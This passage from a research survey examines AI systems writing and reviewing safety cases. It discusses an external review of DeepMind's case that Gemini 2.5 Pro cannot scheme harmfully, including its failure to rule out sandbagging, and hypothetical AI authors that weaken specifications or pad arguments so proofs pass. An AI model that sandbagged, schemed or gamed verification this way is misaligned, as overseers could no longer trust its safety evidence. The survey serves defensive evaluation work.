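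The same dispute has arisen over AI. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that writing safety cases has bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case consists largely of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. But they think many AI safety cases don't meet this standard, since people start writing them once the system is finished and then argue that it is safe because tests have found nothing wrong. They say an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in tests.

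Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, accepts much of the criticism and recommends that safety case writers treat each layer of claims as a proposal and look for reasons it might fail before writing the next. The core of the safety case may include only claims with a direct role in the chain of causes leading to a hazard, such as a claim about what prevents an insulin pump from delivering an overdose. Claims about the competence of the staff or the quality of the tools belong in a separate argument, and only where a particular part of the core needs them. The theorem that the company's access-control program stamps each request with the right date would not belong in the core of its safety case.

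Hawkins also says that authors include some filler "just in case" it turns out to be relevant, a cause that has nothing to do with rewards. This habit seems natural for anyone who expects to be blamed for leaving something out but not for writing too much. An AI author might acquire it too if reviewers marked down missing details more often than irrelevant ones.

### DeepMind's case that Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot scheme harmfully

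In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its top-level claim is that the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming. The argument has two branches, which can be called the threat claim and the capability claim. The threat claim is that a scheming model would need two abilities to cause severe harm: stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans, and basic situational awareness, meaning some understanding of its own circumstances. The capability claim is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. If $H$ stands for severe harm through scheming, $S$ for the required stealth and $A$ for the required awareness, the argument is

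$$H \Rightarrow (S \wedge A), \qquad \neg S \vee \neg A, \qquad \text{therefore } \neg H$$

The conclusion follows if both claims are true, but strong support for one cannot make up for weak support for the other. Suppose a reader is 99% confident in the capability claim and 70% confident in the threat claim. The reader can then be sure only that the conclusion is at least 69% likely (0.99 + 0.70 − 1). Better tests that raised confidence in the capability claim to 99.9% would add less than one percentage point to that minimum, while raising confidence in the threat claim to 80% would add ten.

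*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, April 2026) describes a review by a team of six from outside the company. Each member spent about one day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified the top-level claim before they began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the team worked mainly from public documents.

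DeepMind supported the capability claim by testing the model on tasks designed to require stealth or situational awareness. Barrett and colleagues judged that these tests gave moderate support to the narrow claim that the model does badly on such tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacks the abilities in real use. The tests cover a limited range of situations, and the safety case doesn't rule out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can. The reviewers did not publish numerical estimates of the strength of this evidence because they thought the necessary probabilities would be too subjective and the test results overlapped too much.

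The threat claim had much less support. It depends partly on the premise that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind inferred from this that an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The safety case labels the support for this premise "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found no formal threat modelling, worked examples or data. The closest thing was a short paragraph asserting that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over their company. DeepMind also cited two papers as expert consensus that an AI would need situational awareness, but the reviewers thought the papers showed only that such awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety.

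Barrett and colleagues offer two counterexamples to the premise about humans. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. In each case, someone with access to an important system made a bad change, which needed no stealth to get past the usual controls.

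Of the two incidents, only the CrowdStrike one meets the reviewers' definition of severe harm, which for financial losses means more than $1 billion. Both were accidents, so DeepMind could narrow its premise to deliberate harm. It would then have to explain why controls that miss an accidental fault would catch a deliberate one that looks the same. The CrowdStrike incident makes the premise hard to defend as written, but it does not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could cause severe harm.

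The review also found that basic terms were undefined or unclear. DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in the safety case, so the reviewers had to choose their own definition. They couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, or whether the "model" included the tools and memory it might have when in use. They didn't know whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had published it mainly as research.

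This last uncertainty affects how harsh the review should be. The reviewers applied the standard for a deployment decision and, to counter the authors' bias, set out to show that the system was unsafe. One reviewer, Robin Bloomfield, helped create Assurance 2.0, the framework they used. Some of their complaints are that the safety case departs from that framework's conventions, which doesn't show that the case's conclusion is false.

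The reviewers also praised DeepMind for stating its argument clearly, designing thoughtful tests and releasing them for others to use. They approved of its claim that the model was unable to scheme harmfully, which avoided the harder task of proving that the model was not inclined to. They considered DeepMind unusually open about the argument's reliance on tests and about some of its defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim or the step from one claim to another. They attributed the gaps more to the state of the field than to any fault particular to DeepMind.

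The imbalance could be interpreted as drift, though Barrett and colleagues do not call it that. DeepMind's researchers did their most careful work on the claim they could measure and gave a short paragraph to a premise that the conclusion needed just as much. However, they may have written about what they knew best, or mainly wanted to publish their tests, which is one of the purposes the reviewers considered. The tests were also needed, since the capability claim would have little support without them. DeepMind itself had listed some weaknesses in the argument about human oversight, which made them easier for a reviewer to pursue.

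### Certified robustness to tiny image changes

Neither Nimrod nor DeepMind's safety case involved machine-checked proofs. Research on image classifiers comes closer, because many researchers there chose to work on a property that they could prove. Classifiers can make mistakes when someone changes an image so slightly that a person would not notice. A certificate of robustness is a proof that no change up to a given size can alter the classifier's answer on a particular image. For a classifier $f$, an image $x$ and a limit $\varepsilon$, it guarantees that

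$$f(x+\delta) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The condition on $\delta$ means that no colour value in the image changes by more than $\varepsilon$. A common limit for small images is 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. An image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, and each can take any of 17 levels, so a single certificate can cover about $17^{3072}$ images, a number with more than 3,700 digits. But it doesn't cover the same picture made uniformly brighter by 9 steps, which most people would struggle to tell from the original. It also doesn't cover the picture turned slightly or with a sticker in one corner.

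*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), by Justin Gilmer and colleagues, criticised research on defences against altered images for studying abstract games with little connection to real attacks. For example, someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter has no reason to keep the changes within a small fixed limit, and can crop the picture or take a new one. Gilmer and colleagues proposed that researchers who present a set of rules for attackers as a security problem should give at least one realistic example that fits those rules. They asked for at least an honest rough outline, not a full analysis of a real product. The requirement applied only to research that claims to be about security, so researchers could still study tiny changes to learn how classifiers work.

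The usual justification for studying tiny changes is that they were a first step. A precise definition lets researchers compare methods and expose defences that don't work. A model must also resist tiny changes to resist any larger set of changes that includes them, just as the company's safety case needs the access claim. Researchers later developed certificates for other changes, including rotations and patches of limited size.

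This defence is partly reasonable, and the later certificates show that work on an easily defined problem can lead to more realistic ones. But every certificate still covers only changes that someone has defined mathematically. The maker of a self-driving car needs something closer to a formula for every image that a person would recognise as a stop sign, and no one has one. Whether the early emphasis on tiny changes was drift depends on what researchers would otherwise have studied. If the alternatives were too vague to make progress on, starting with the provable property did little harm. The harm would be greater if a company used the certificate in a safety case to suggest that its classifier could withstand real attackers.

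### What carries over to AI authors

Confirmation bias could carry over most directly to AI systems, because it arises from the task. A company that tells an AI system to argue that a product is safe gives it the goal that Leveson thinks distorts human judgement, and the system may have learned from human-written safety cases that contain the same bias. Experiments on AI-written cases are needed to test whether AI systems behave this way.

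The company's own motives also remain when an AI writes the safety argument. Another of Kelly's traps is the "apologetic" safety case, which avoids uncomfortable truths so that the developer doesn't have to consider an expensive redesign. An AI author has no career to protect and isn't paid, but the company still decides which drafts to accept and how to reward them.

The biggest difference between human and AI authors is how much time and money they need to write a safety case. According to Haddon-Cave, the Nimrod safety case took the manufacturer four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds, which limited how much even authors who valued bulk could write. An AI system can add a hundred pages almost for free, but review still takes a lot of work. A single round of comments on DeepMind's safety case took four person-months, and developers want to release models quickly. When the reviewers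 pooled their notes from a first individual reading, the notes already contained many of the doubts they later developed, and reviewers with more relevant experience had found more of them. A short reading by several experienced people might therefore catch many of the problems, at least in a safety case as clearly written as DeepMind's.

An AI author might also lack knowledge that the people who operate and maintain a system have. The engineers and crews at the Nimrod's base played no part in writing its safety case, and few of them knew it existed, although they knew most about how the aircraft flew and what went wrong with it. An AI system that works only from design documents and source code would repeat this mistake. It would also tend to favour proofs, because a verifier needs the same material.

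Finally, people can be held responsible for what they sign. The Nimrod inquiry criticised individual managers at all three organisations, and the prospect of such criticism gives human authors some reason to be careful. An AI author has no comparable reputation or career to lose. Barrett and colleagues recommend that the organisation act as the author of a safety case and take responsibility for it. If the company with the coding agent followed this advice, it could not excuse a missing hazard by saying an AI system had written the list.

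## Studies of AI systems that write or review safety arguments

Researchers have asked language models to draft safety cases, review them and turn their claims into logic. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) already expects some of this work to spread, since its roadmap for AI says that certification documents "can also be auto generated". Graydon and Lehman, who work on safety-critical aircraft systems at NASA, quote this line in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025) and look for evidence to support it.

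### Reproducing safety cases that people wrote

Graydon and Lehman found 14 works that propose using language models for safety arguments. Seven would have the model write all or part of the argument, six would have it look for defeaters, and four would have it translate parts of the argument into logic. Only eight of the 14 describe a study of how well the idea works.

In four studies, researchers quizzed the model. One group asked it 13 questions about safety cases, including how many kinds of element a safety case diagram has, and gave it six small writing tasks. Online manuals contain the answers to such questions, so a good score shows little more than that the model has learned the manuals' contents.

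Six works tested whether a model could reproduce something a person had written, such as a fragment of an argument. Graydon and Lehman discount the results because the examples came from papers published before the models' training data was collected, so a model may have been repeating what it had already seen. They add that the examples were small academic ones that leave out much of what aircraft standards require. They conclude that nobody has shown an ability that carries over to full safety arguments in any field.

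Even a perfect reproduction would not show that an argument is relevant, because relevance depends on the system. Suppose another company had published a safety case for a coding agent without network access, and its list of harms rightly omitted sending files over the network. A model that reproduced this safety case word for word would get full marks, but the list would be incomplete for the agent in the running example, which can use the network.

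AI systems can also produce filler when nobody rewards it. Graydon and Lehman show Google's AI summary for a search about safety cases for "PES", which presumably stands for programmable electronic systems. The summary instead described personal protective equipment, listing masks, gloves and full body suits as examples. The description is true but doesn't help someone who has to certify a flight computer. Graydon and Lehman compare such output to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, speech produced without regard for the truth.

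### The safety case for Baidu Apollo

In *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo*, Odu, Belle and Wang describe their reproduction test in enough detail to show what such a score can miss. Apollo is an open-source self-driving system, and the safety case concerns the component that predicts where nearby vehicles and pedestrians will go. The researchers first wrote the safety case by hand, with 38 elements that include 15 claims and five items of evidence.

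Two of the researchers then scored their own safety case on nine criteria. Most concern form, such as clarity, ambiguity and correct use of the notation. Only one, the presence of defeaters and counter-evidence, clearly concerns the substance of the argument, and none covers whether the list of hazards is complete. The average score was 1.28 on a scale where 1 is best and 5 is worst.

Next, they had GPT-4o write a safety case for the same component, running each of two prompts five times. The short prompt only asked for a safety case. The long prompt supplied the template behind the human-written version, facts about Apollo from the researchers' own work, an explanation of the notation and a worked example from another system. The result scored 0.82 for similarity in meaning to the human-written safety case with the long prompt and 0.21 with the short one. The scores for exact matches were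 0.39 with the long prompt and 0.01 with the short one.

The long prompt contained much of the answer, so the difference reflects the value of the human work more than the model's ability. The template method comes from an earlier paper, *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (Odu, Belle and colleagues, 2024), which found that models could follow a template but sometimes misunderstood the relationships it prescribed, and that they fell short of human experts.

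Odu, Belle and Wang wanted to know whether a model could outperform experts, but they couldn't find out with their measure because it gives the highest score to a perfect copy of the human-written safety case. A better safety case would score lower.

The human-written version could have been better. It assumes that every obstacle is a vehicle or a pedestrian and that all obstacles act independently, although drivers often brake because the car in front of them does. The hazard analysis lists wrong predictions but not late or missing ones. One requirement limits the average error in an obstacle's predicted position to a millimetre, which is far more precise than anyone can be about a pedestrian. Correcting these faults would not have made an AI author's version more similar to the human-written one, and might have made it less similar.

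Odu and colleagues acknowledge that Apollo's developers had not reviewed the human-written safety case. They also deferred a study in which people would judge the AI's version on criteria such as the nine above. The published results therefore show that GPT-4o can write something resembling a particular document when given most of the material for it, but they don't show whether either document makes a good argument.

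### Which faults AI reviewers notice

If AI systems were good at spotting irrelevant claims, a company could use one to review what another had written. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash as reviewers in *LLMs as Judges*. Each model reviewed four published arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way of drawing safety cases as diagrams. Each review applied one of four criteria. With three kinds of prompt and five runs of each combination, this produced 960 reviews.

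One of the researchers rated every review for usefulness, again from 1 (best) to 5. The table gives averages over the four models, calculated from the published scores. The short prompt only describes the criterion, while the two detailed prompts break the review into steps.

| Criterion | What the reviewer looks for | Usefulness, short prompt | Usefulness, detailed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument comprehension | How the evidence connects to the main claim | 4.0 | 3.2 |
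| Well-formedness | Circular arguments, claims without support, repeated labels | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Expressive sufficiency | Ambiguous or incomplete wording | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| Argument criticism and defeat | Whether the support is sufficient | 4.0 | 3.2 |

Coverage and relevance appear by name only in the detailed prompts for argument criticism and defeat. The short prompt for that criterion is just a request for criticisms and defeaters. The detailed prompt for argument comprehension touches on relevance, since it includes a question about whether the evidence relates to the main goal. Well-formedness and expressive sufficiency concern form. The well-formedness test requires a claim to have evidence, but the evidence doesn't have to be relevant.

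The models were most useful on well-formedness, perhaps partly because faults of form are easy to confirm. Two of the diagrams used the same label for different elements, and the models consistently found at least half of the repeated labels. Nobody knew how many faults of relevance or coverage the arguments contained, so the study can't show how many the models missed.

A detailed review can still be unhelpful. The researcher also rated how informative each review was, meaning how concretely it explained its points. On argument criticism, the reviews from detailed prompts averaged 1.4 for informativeness, close to the best possible score, but a worse 3.2 for usefulness. For example, one criticism in DeepSeek-R1's review of the Apollo safety case was that test logs used to support two claims might not be enough for both if they did not fully cover design and operation. The same could be said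 of almost any evidence, and the criticism doesn't establish whether these logs have a gap.

The models also had to judge relevance mostly from wording, because they saw the text of each argument but not the documents it cited. They could not check, for example, whether a test report supported the claim above it. They often flagged the missing documents as a problem, which doesn't help an engineer who has them. They could do better at spotting claims with no support at all. DeepSeek-R1 noticed that a safety case for a drug pump gave no evidence for its claim that the pump prevents overdoses. Gemini 2.0 Flash noticed this too, but it also wrongly said that another claim lacked evidence, apparently because the two claims shared a label.

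Yu and colleagues had the models score the arguments as well as criticise them. The models' average scores all fell between 2.5 and 3.75, but they disagreed about individual arguments. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement, is 1 when raters agree fully and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. It was negative for nine of the 12 combinations of criterion and prompt, and never exceeded 0.15. A company that used one model's scores to reward an AI author might therefore get a quite different safety case if it used another model's scores instead. All four models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer ones may agree more.

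### What disappears when a claim becomes formal

A claim can also lose its relevance when someone translates it from English into logic. *People struggle to produce good assurance cases* (Bloomfield, 2025) reports a trial of this step. Robin Bloomfield, working with John Rushby, had Google's Gemini Pro express each of 285 claims from real safety cases as a subject, a verb and an object. The model then translated each result back into English for comparison with the original.

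The new English matched the original directly for 101 claims (35%) and kept its meaning with minor differences for 148 (52%). For the other 36 (13%), some of the meaning had changed or disappeared. Such errors add up in a long argument. If the errors were independent and a conclusion depended on ten of these claims, the chance that all ten had kept their meaning would be $(249/285)^{10}$, or about 26%.

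Bloomfield's examples show what was lost:

| Original wording | After formalisation |
|---|---|
| "socio-technical-financial-political complexities" | "complexities" |
| "internal and external non-nominal conditions" | "postulated non-nominal conditions" |
| "necessary to support safe operations" | Nothing |

The first two changes affect coverage. A claim that a team has considered "complexities" is true even if the team considered the technical ones but ignored the financial and political ones. Similarly, a claim about abnormal ("non-nominal") conditions is no longer explicitly about both those inside the system and those outside it. The third change removes the words that tied the claim to safety, so a proof of the shortened claim could establish that something is in place, but not that it is what safe operation requires.

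Gemini Pro also turned phrases that were not assertions into claims. It rewrote a heading that began "Periodic review" as a statement that the review is performed. If someone then supported that statement with a calendar entry, the safety case would contain a verified claim that no engineer had made.

The format explains these changes better than drift does. Its three slots leave little room for qualifiers, and the model had no proof to complete, so an easier claim would have given it no advantage. Bloomfield concludes that such simple statements are inadequate for complex claims and recommends a richer notation. The 13% figure may be too low, because translating a claim back into English can hide an error in the first translation.

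These accidental losses would matter more if an AI author formalised a claim several times and kept whichever version it could prove. For the company's access claim, the provable version might omit "every" from "every file request outside the workspace".

### Choosing between safety research proposals

Relevance is often a matter of expert judgement, so it helps to know how closely AI systems agree with experts on similar questions. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four researchers scored the proposals for each research question from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were strongly confident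 in their preference and the scores differed by at least two points.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The margin of error is about ten percentage points, and almost all the models scored too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would have agreed on 77%, based on comparing the labels with scores drawn at random from the researchers in the other discussion pair. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where one of those researchers had scored both proposals.

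People find this difficult too. Agreement among the researchers was only 53% before the discussions, and 68% for confident preferences afterward. The 77% applies to the clearest cases, so a company whose reviewers had to judge every claim in a safety case, including the doubtful ones, should expect less agreement.

Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions. If these are among the 92 pairs, it got only about four of the other 18 right, which is much worse than guessing. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals answer the same question, models pay too much attention to how well each proposal answers it. In a safety case, a model with this bias might favour a theorem whose title matches a hazard over a test that reveals more about the hazard.

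Baig and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance on this task, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. But the test may underestimate both models and people. In a discussion of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought that Fable 5 had done little reasoning and had no web search.

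*IdeaTaste* (2026) also provides evidence that AI systems present ideas better than they choose them. Six models wrote more than 90,000 research proposals based on papers available in 2025. Experts compared some of the proposals with papers that people published in 2026, without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the human work in presentation and were furthest behind in expected success. Reviewers often treat polish as a sign of careful thought, but it may be a poor sign in AI-written safety cases.

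### AI drafting in practice

Some safety engineers already use AI systems to criticise their arguments. *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) describes a trial in which a model proposed defeaters, or reasons to doubt an argument, and eight practitioners added about 32% of them to their safety cases. A commercial tool for writing safety cases can now propose defeaters too. Poor suggestions waste some of a reviewer's time, but they are less risky than poor claims in the safety case itself, which could create false confidence.

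Bloomfield also describes a research tool that drafts the argument. It starts from the top-level claim and works down to the evidence, using a library of rules about how one kind of claim supports another, which he calls theories. This lets it report evidence that the argument never uses, such as the theorem about date stamps in the company's safety case. Reviewers would then spend their time judging whether the theories are valid and relevant. The tool could also generate every argument that meets a given constraint and choose among them by cost. If proofs were the cheapest evidence, choosing by cost alone would favour the arguments that relied on them most.

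It is uncertain how much a company would save by having AI write its safety cases. Six of the 14 works in the NASA survey give cost as a reason to use language models, but Graydon and Lehman argue that thinking is the hard part and that automation saves only some of the typing. People would still have to supervise the model, and nobody has measured how well they do it. Graydon and Lehman suggest comparing AI tools with cheaper aids as well as with unaided experts. For instance, if a model has only learned common patterns of argument, a printed list of those patterns might help engineers as much.

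Bloomfield adds that writing a safety case can itself be useful, because it makes engineers understand their system. British nuclear regulators treat safety cases partly as a way for operators to show this understanding. At the company, an engineer who had to list the ways the agent could do harm might wonder what it could send over the network, but would have less reason to ask if an AI system supplied the finished list.

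None of these studies measured drift, and their designs made it unlikely to appear. In the Apollo study, the long prompt's template largely determined what kinds of claim GPT-4o would make. People had already written the claims that Gemini Pro translated and the arguments that the four models reviewed. The proposals in TASTE were for experiments, not proofs. No AI author had to decide how much of a safety case to devote to proved claims, and no study compared what an AI author argues with and without a verifier checking its work.

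## Testing whether a proved claim bears on safety

A company can examine what an AI author has proved without knowing whether the author tends to drift toward irrelevant claims. Most of the methods come from hardware and software verification, where engineers have long needed to know whether a successful proof showed anything meaningful. Some methods change the claim, the program or the argument and check whether the proof still succeeds. Others compare the formal statement with what people meant by it.

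### Vacuity detection

Chip designers met the problem of vacuous claims early. They use model checkers, programs that examine every state a design can reach, to check rules such as "every request is eventually granted":

$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{request} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,\text{grant})$$

Here **G** means "at every moment" and **F** means "now or at some later moment". If a wiring mistake keeps any requests from reaching the circuit, the rule holds trivially, because there are no requests to grant.

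In 1997, Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM published a way to detect this automatically. The method replaces part of the rule with a constant that makes the rule stricter, then runs the model checker again. With "false" in place of the grant, the rule becomes "every request leads to something impossible", which can hold only if no request ever occurs. If the stricter rule passes, the original was vacuous. If it fails, the model checker produces a run of the design that contains a request, and an engineer can see how the circuit grants it.

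Beer and colleagues reported that about 20% of formulas held trivially in the first runs on a new hardware design, and that these results always pointed to a real problem. The figure is based on one company's experience, not a count over a published set of designs. In 1999, Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi extended the method to every part of a rule and to a much more expressive logical language. Their extension requires roughly one extra run per part.

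The access claim is that if a request lies outside the workspace, the program refuses it. Replacing the refusal with "false" turns this into the claim that no request ever lies outside the workspace. If an AI author had defined a "request" as the name of a file inside the workspace, a verifier could prove this new claim, and the access claim would be vacuous. Replacing the condition with "true" instead gives the claim that the program refuses every request. A program that does this is useless to the company but not dangerous. Ben-David and Kupferman, in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results*, likewise observe that users find some vacuity results highly informative and others meaningless.

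Certora's *Checking Specifications* describes a simpler test, used by a verifier for programs that handle cryptocurrency. The verifier adds the statement "false" to the end of each rule. If it can prove that statement, the rule's assumptions contradict one another. Such contradictions often come from a combination of requirements, so someone who reads the requirements one at a time may miss them. Certora also offers advanced checks for unnecessary assumptions, but recommends starting with the basic checks because the advanced ones flag some rules that are fine.

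Vacuity detection takes little compute or human time, but it catches only claims whose condition never arises. Suppose the author has added the assumption that no path contains two dots. Many requests outside the workspace have no dots in their paths, so the claim's condition still arises and the claim passes, although it no longer covers the requests that made the original proof fail. An author under pressure to pass would need to leave only one case in which the condition arises. Moon and Varshney put AI-written specifications through a vacuity check and a test with a deliberate error before verifying them, and the specification with the blank field still got through.

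### Mutation testing

*Sanity Checks in Formal Verification* argues that vacuity detection, which alters the claim, and mutation testing, which alters the system, are essentially the same check, since both repeat the verification on a changed input. In mutation testing, a tool makes a small change to a program, such as a careless programmer might make, and reruns the verifier with the same specification. If the proof still succeeds, the specification may be weak.

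Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025) built such a tool for Dafny, *MutDafny*, which makes 40 kinds of change, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to" or deleting a statement. They adapted some from tools for other languages and derived others from past bug fixes in Dafny projects.

Suppose a tool makes 12 damaged versions of the company's access-control program. Two aren't valid programs. Of the other ten, the proof fails for seven and still succeeds for three. *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification* (2026), which tests AI-written claims about hardware, would score this as

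$$\frac{\text{killed}}{\text{total} - \text{invalid}} = \frac{7}{12 - 2} = 70\%$$

The three survivors matter more than the score. One swaps two checks whose order makes no difference, so it behaves exactly like the original. Another writes the wrong time in the log, which doesn't affect the access claim. The third skips the step that resolves `..` in a path, so the agent can get the customer records. Someone has to tell these apart, which takes time. Amaral and colleagues ran their tool on 794 programs and examined 284 survivors by hand, which led them to five weak specifications.

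*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) automates much of the work of showing that a specification is weak, meaning that it allows more than one behaviour. The tool looks for a damaged version of a program that still passes verification, and for an input on which the damaged and original versions give different results. One program in the collection counts the rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too big, but its specification requires only that the answer not be negative. For a ladder whose only rung is at height 463, with steps of at most 1, the original program returns 462. A damaged version returns 0 and also passes verification. The tool found such evidence for 92% of the 3,323 weak specifications in the collection. It also showed that, of 218 specifications people had labelled by hand, 19 labelled "strong" were weak.

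A specification can be weak, in that it allows more than one behaviour, and still be enough for safety. The access claim lets the program either grant or refuse a request inside the workspace, and neither choice exposes customer records.

The scores also need careful interpretation. Misu and colleagues scored three specifications for the method that swaps upper and lower case, using 33 damaged versions of it. An empty specification got 9%, because the verifier failed on some versions for reasons unrelated to the specification. An exact one got only 94%, because two of the versions behaved like the original.

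Even a perfect score wouldn't establish relevance, because damaging a program tests a claim only against faults in that program. The theorem about date stamps could catch every fault in the date-stamping code and still be irrelevant to safety. The access claim's relevance ratio would stay at about 1.05 even if a specification caught every damaged version, because most unsafe systems in the earlier example are unsafe for some other reason.

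To estimate relevance directly, the company would have to damage the whole set-up, for example by leaving a password in the workspace or using an agent trained to hide harmful code. If the proof failed for one of ten such set-ups, the ratio would be about 1.1. The accuracy of this estimate would depend on the choice of set-ups, and a set-up with a realistic hidden danger takes far more work to build than a program with a changed symbol.

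An author rewarded for a high score could copy the program's behaviour into the specification, as in the misled specification that required the two-dots bug. Such a specification rejects every damaged version that decides any request differently from the program, even one that repairs the bug. The hardware study sends surviving versions back to the AI author so that it can strengthen its claims. This helps if the design is right but could reward copying if the design is wrong.

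### Proof cores

Mutation testing makes one change at a time. A proof core is a set of program parts and assumptions about the program that is enough for the proof, so anything outside the core could change without affecting the result.

*Efficient Generation of Inductive Validity Cores for Safety Properties* (Ghassabani, Gacek and Whalen, 2016) describes the simplest way to find an inductive validity core, a set of model parts that is enough to prove a claim. The method removes each part in turn and tries to prove the claim again, putting the part back only if the proof fails. The paper's example is a small filter that combines each input with the previous output, takes the absolute value of the result and adds it to a running total. The proof that the total never falls below zero depends on the absolute value but not the combining step, so the claim would hold however that step worked.

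Suppose the company's program resolves any dots in a path, compares the resolved path with the workspace's location, and grants or refuses the request. If the core contains the comparison but not the step that resolves dots, a reviewer should suspect that the specification doesn't cover paths with dots.

Repeating the proof for each part is slow, so practical tools take the core from the solver that found the proof. Tomb and Joshi (2025), in *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification*, added this to Dafny. Their interpretation depends on what the proof left unused:

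- A goal outside the core holds only because the assumptions contradict one another.
- An assumption outside the core is unnecessary.
- Code outside the core is either unreachable or unconstrained by the specification.

On four collections of industrial code, finding the cores increased total verification time by 20% to 73%, although a typical proof took hardly any longer. It produced 707 warnings, roughly three quarters of them for redundant assumptions or assertions, which don't undermine a proof. The most serious problem it found was a contradiction in Dafny's own background axioms. On one of the projects, finding the cores produced 78 warnings, while adding "false" at points throughout the code produced 2,897, too many for developers to sort through.

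A proof can use every line of a program and still establish very little. *ProofPulse* (Silva, Martins and Mendes, 2026) compared cores with human labels for AI-written Dafny programs. The cores flagged only 13 of the 34 specifications that people had labelled weak, and none of the 184 labelled strong. A flag is therefore good evidence of a problem, but checking for flags is a poor way to confirm that a specification is strong. The true detection rate is probably even lower, because the labels come from a hand-labelled collection in which DafnyCert found weak specifications marked as strong.

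An AI author could also make unnecessary material look necessary by using it in a proof. If the proof of the access claim uses a lemma about date stamps, the solver's core may include that lemma. Removing the lemma and rerunning the prover would show that it isn't needed, if the prover can find a proof without it.

### Deletion tests on the argument

The same procedure works on a whole safety case if someone has written the argument in formal logic. A program deletes each claim in turn and restores it only if the top-level claim no longer follows. The unused-evidence check in Bloomfield's drafting tool has a similar purpose. In the drifted version of the company's safety case, the conclusion might need only one of the forty theorems. A reviewer could then read that theorem's statement and skip the other thirty-nine.

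The reviewer would also have to try deleting conditions from the rules that connect the claims, because an author can add irrelevant ones there. Suppose a rule states that the agent is safe if the program refuses outside requests, the red team finds nothing, the list of harms is complete and every request carries the right date. Deleting the theorem about dates then breaks the argument, so the test marks it as necessary, even though the first three conditions are enough. The rule is still true, since anything that follows from three premises also follows from those three plus a fourth.

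A deletion test can also discard claims that matter. Suppose the company has proved that the operating system also blocks outside requests. Either proof alone supports the conclusion, so the test deletes whichever is checked first. Ghassabani and colleagues note that a proof can have several minimal cores, none more correct than the others.

Real proofs rest on assumptions that may be false, so a second barrier is useful. If each barrier has a 10% chance of failing in practice, and the failures are independent, both fail only 1% of the time. Deleting one of the proofs removes the evidence for a tenfold reduction in risk, even though the conclusion still follows from the other proof. For a mixed argument, the better test is how far confidence in the conclusion falls when a claim is removed. This requires probability estimates, which no verifier can provide.

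### Statements fixed in advance

All these tests examine a claim after the author has chosen it. People can instead write the theorem before the prover starts, as mathematicians did for some of the Erdős problems. An engineer at the company would write the formal access claim, including how it treats two dots. The AI system would then have to prove that claim or report failure, and could no longer add an assumption to make the proof pass.

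Even when a theorem's text is fixed, its meaning depends on the definitions around it. Moon and Varshney kept their main theorem identical byte for byte and let the AI system write a separate proof file. That file also described how the software corresponded to the theorem, so people have to check that description too.

Whoever writes the statement should not see material that could bias it. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) applies this principle to coding tasks whose tests may contradict the instructions. One AI agent turns the instructions into a Lean specification without seeing the tests, another formalises the tests, and Lean checks whether any program could satisfy both. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the method produced a machine-checked proof of conflict for 51% of the tasks that the researchers had deliberately corrupted.

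A proof that two translations conflict cannot show that either one is faithful to the original task. In a manual audit, 52 of 60 proofs of conflict used faithful translations. The other eight were formally sound but didn't establish a conflict in the original task.

Fixing the statements in advance takes expert time, and some of them will turn out to be false. If the access claim fails for paths with two dots, someone other than the author should decide whether to repair the program or weaken the claim. Of the methods here, this one leaves an author the least room to drift, because the author can't change what it has to prove. It can still choose which statements to work on first, and given forty statements with equal credit for each proof, it would start with the easy ones. The engineer could also choose a statement that is irrelevant to safety.

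### Checks against examples

A formal statement is easier to judge by what it allows in particular cases. Lahiri notes that tests on right and wrong outputs don't need a finished program. The company could therefore use them to compare two versions of the access claim. The prefix version forbids granting access to any path that doesn't begin with "workspace". The resolved version resolves any dots in the path, then forbids granting access to anything outside the folder.

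| Request that the program grants | Should the claim allow this? | Prefix version | Resolved version |
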